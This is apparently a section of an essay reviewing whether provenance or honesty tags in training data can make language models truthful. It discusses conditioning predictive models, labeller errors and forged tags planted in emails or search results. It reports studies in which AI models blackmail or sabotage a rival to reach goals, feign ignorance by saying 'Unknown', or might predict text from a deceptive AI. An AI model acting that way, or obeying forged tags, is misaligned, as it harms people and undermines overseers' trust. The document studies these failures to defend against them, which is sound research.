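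But a model can also learn to say "I don't know" as a matter of style. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy on answerable ones by 19.8 points. The share of reasoning texts from which a checker couldn't recover the right answer rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%, so in many cases the model had apparently worked out the answer and chose "Unknown" anyway. This happened however the option was worded. A tag for text that admits ignorance could likewise teach a model to say it doesn't know an answer when it does.

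### Asking for a writer who knows

The optimistic argument for tags is that a large model has already learned how careful experts write and what they conclude, as well as how other people write and what they conclude. If so, the right tag could elicit an accurate answer without teaching the model anything new. The truthful-persona hypothesis gives one reason this might work across subjects.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop this idea at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what a "camera" will record, where the camera stands for the whole process that collects text and turns it into training data. In this framing, the prompt is what the camera has just recorded, and the model infers which state of the world would best explain it and predicts what the camera would record next.

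Hubinger and colleagues tested how a document's heading affects what GPT-3.5 writes. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to present the document as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model announced a full solution and began to outline one. They point out that they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt, because they had asked for a document that claims to solve the problem and had received one.

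That difficulty applies to every tag. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a camera that guards a diamond. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens that shows the same picture. A user can ask a predictive model what follows if the camera shows a diamond, but not what follows if the diamond is there. Similarly, a developer can ask for text that appeared at a reference work's web address, but not for text that is true.

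One suggested remedy is to add more observations, such as a date other than 1 April, news coverage from reliable outlets, and signed endorsements by researchers. Suppose a model initially assigns odds of 9 to 1 that a paper is a parody, and a real paper is ten times as likely as a parody to receive an endorsement. Two independent endorsements then make the odds 100 to 9 that the paper is real. But reviewers endorse a paper containing an error they would all miss as readily as a correct one, so no number of endorsements changes the odds that a paper contains such an error.

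Another risk is that a request for a better answer than a person could plausibly write may lead the model to predict what an AI would write, and that AI might be trying to deceive its readers. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game suggested great human players in 1990 but a computer by 2022. They consider predicting AI-written text a major danger of conditioning, though they still think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get very capable work from such models.

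### What labellers can check

A developer might tag each statement "true" or "false" regardless of its source, but people can do this only for statements they can check. The model could then learn to follow the "true" tag with what is true, or with what labellers rate as true. These differ where labellers cannot judge a statement correctly, which is often where a user most needs help.

Training may even favour the labellers' opinion. Suppose that they get 2% of the labels wrong. If these are careless slips, no rule can predict them, and a model that tracks the truth does as well as possible. If they all come from misconceptions that the labellers share, a model that has learned the misconceptions can predict every label. A model that knows only the truth pays an extra

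−0.98 · ln 0.98 − 0.02 · ln 0.02 ≈ 0.10 nats

per label on average. The difference is about the same when the model predicts the statements from the labels. That is a small incentive, but Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model learned to separate true examples from false ones for only 0.06 nats.

Honesty is even harder to label than truth. Labelers can't tell from a web page what the model represents as true, because the model didn't write it. They can judge only whether the page's author seems candid, and they judge that largely by the author's manner. This is why the IDK methods start from a particular model's own predictions or answers.

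Recent successes in correcting models have come on problems where the results can be checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks could measure them. They contrast them with hard-to-supervise tasks, where other researchers have argued that flawed human judgement lets errors go unnoticed.

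### Whether truth is the simpler lesson

Those who think tags can steer a model toward honesty can reply that truth is easier to learn than the labellers' opinion. To reproduce the labels exactly, a model has to learn both what is true and where the labellers are wrong. Truth alone is simpler and applies to every subject. If training favours simple, general features, the model might learn truth and treat the labellers' mistakes as noise.

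Hubinger and colleagues also rely on simplicity. They expect training on prediction to produce a plain predictor, because prediction is such a simple goal. Their argument doesn't help this reply much, because a plain predictor of labels would predict them even where they are wrong.

The evidence is mixed on whether models learn truth as a general feature. In the toy experiments, a model developed an internal signal for truth without help from style. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca to answer some questions truthfully, it also became more truthful on unrelated ones. But Krestnikov's models did not favor truth over a consistent false rule, and Haller and colleagues found that truth signals weaken when the wording is unusual.

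Slocum and colleagues implanted falsehoods in models and found that standard truth classifiers accepted most of them, so the signal seems to follow what a model has learned to believe. That is a defect when measuring reliability, but it is the right signal for honesty, since a model that reports a mistaken belief is still being honest.

None of these experiments used a tag from labellers with known blind spots, which is the case in dispute. A test could use a program that labels short sums correctly but marks any long sum "correct" if its last digit is right. Researchers would train a model on sums tagged by this program, nearly all of them short, and then request long ones under the "correct" tag. Right totals would suggest that the model had learned correctness, while totals that were right only in the last digit would suggest that it had learned the program's labelling rule. The model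 would need separate practice with long sums, so that weak arithmetic couldn't explain a failure. Adding more long sums to the tagged data would show how much exposure to the blind spot it takes to change the result.

### Forged tags

Tags can be forged. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a web address in the training data is only another observation, which someone could have faked or mislabelled. They advise developers to train only on genuine labels and to commit to this as visibly as possible, so that the model has no basis for predicting false ones. They think a false tag in a prompt should do no harm if none appeared in training. A user relies on this when requesting a Wikipedia page that doesn't exist, because the tag in that prompt is false.

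Tags are easiest to forge in the prompt. A tag made of ordinary words, such as a web address, can appear in an email or search result that the model reads. A reserved token is safer because the developer's software can strip it from everything that users and websites supply, and a separate control channel gives similar protection. Neither protects against someone who runs their own copy of the model.

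A forged tag does more damage the more a model relies on that tag. On simple questions, Sutradhar and Roger's model usually acted on false facts in the special field it had learned to treat as true. Suppose a "verified" tag is right 98% of the time, so a tagged claim is 49 times as likely to be true as false. If forgeries then make up a tenth of all such tags, each on a false claim, only 88.2% of tagged claims are true and the odds fall to about 7.5 to 1. A model trained before the forgeries appeared would still treat the odds as 49 to 1.

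Someone who wanted a model to conceal what it knows could also forge a tag for a writer who knows little. When a user requested a low rating, Maia-2 kept most of its chess knowledge but didn't use it.

### Labels and reasons

Work on shaping a model's character suggests how far an honesty tag might generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival to reach its goal. Training Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the scenes also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on three million tokens of advice to people facing their own dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenes that resembled the test.

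A bare tag is closer to the less effective examples, because it marks a text as good without saying why. Developers could add documents that explain what a tag means and why it matters. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support for this. They trained models on documents about the intended behaviour before fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents. Neither group tested provenance or quality tags.

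Kutasov and colleagues also found that a name can act much like a tag. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had some other name, which suggests that part of its good conduct depended on the word "Claude". Similarly, later models trained on documents about Claude's intended character gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. The effect of an honesty tag could also be limited to one character, leaving the model's other statements unchanged.

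OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models differed as expected. They scored about the same on most tests in realistic conversations, and their averages didn't differ significantly on tasks where the model acts as an agent. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did better.

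An honesty tag trained on one kind of text may likewise stop working on other kinds, and developers can't easily tell in advance whether it will. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to predict how training will shape its models' alignment.

### Comparing designs

Experiments on other kinds of tags bear on four choices that the designer of an honesty tag would face:

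| Choice | Evidence so far | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Label sentences or whole documents | For toxicity, a tag on each sentence worked much better than one for the document | Sentences or single claims |
| Opaque or meaningful tags | Random strings matched real web domains in pretraining, and models followed "Florp" as readily as "Reward" | Opaque, reserved tokens |
| Mix in untagged text or not | Models trained only on tagged pages did badly on untagged questions | Some untagged text, or a cooldown |
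| Vary style within each truth label or not | No direct test with tags in pretraining | Varied style, on theoretical grounds |

Labelling single claims suits honesty because a writer may know some of the things on a page and guess others. The label's position in an answer also matters. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, the IDK token worked better after the answer than in place of it. Guo and colleagues point out that a confidence score at the end can't show which step of the reasoning went wrong, whereas a marker in the middle appears while there is still time to look something up.

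One advantage of meaningful tags is that users can invent new ones, as they could with CTRL's web addresses. For honesty this is mostly a liability, because forgers can invent them too. Untagged training text keeps a model usable without tags, but it doesn't stop the model from depending on a tag when one is present. Jia and Wu found this dependence even when only a small fraction of the training questions had tags, so an audit that moves the tags is necessary whatever the mixture.

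Varying the style has the strongest argument but the least evidence. If true and false statements appear equally often in encyclopaedic prose and in chat, style no longer predicts the label, and a model has to find another way to predict it. The closest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who kept a set of harmful requests the same and added only descriptions of software tools and more elaborate instructions. The model then improved faster on quite different tests, although the effect was small.

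Varying the form of the documents may not be enough. OpenAI's documents included research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film plots, but they all described similar dilemmas, and their effect weakened in situations unlike those dilemmas. The documents under each label probably have to vary as much in subject as in style.

A developer would most likely use a language model to produce the variants, and that could introduce a new stylistic clue. If people wrote the true statements and a machine wrote the false ones, the tag would also mark which prose was machine-written. The true and false statements therefore need to go through the same rewriting, and someone then has to check that the true ones are still true.
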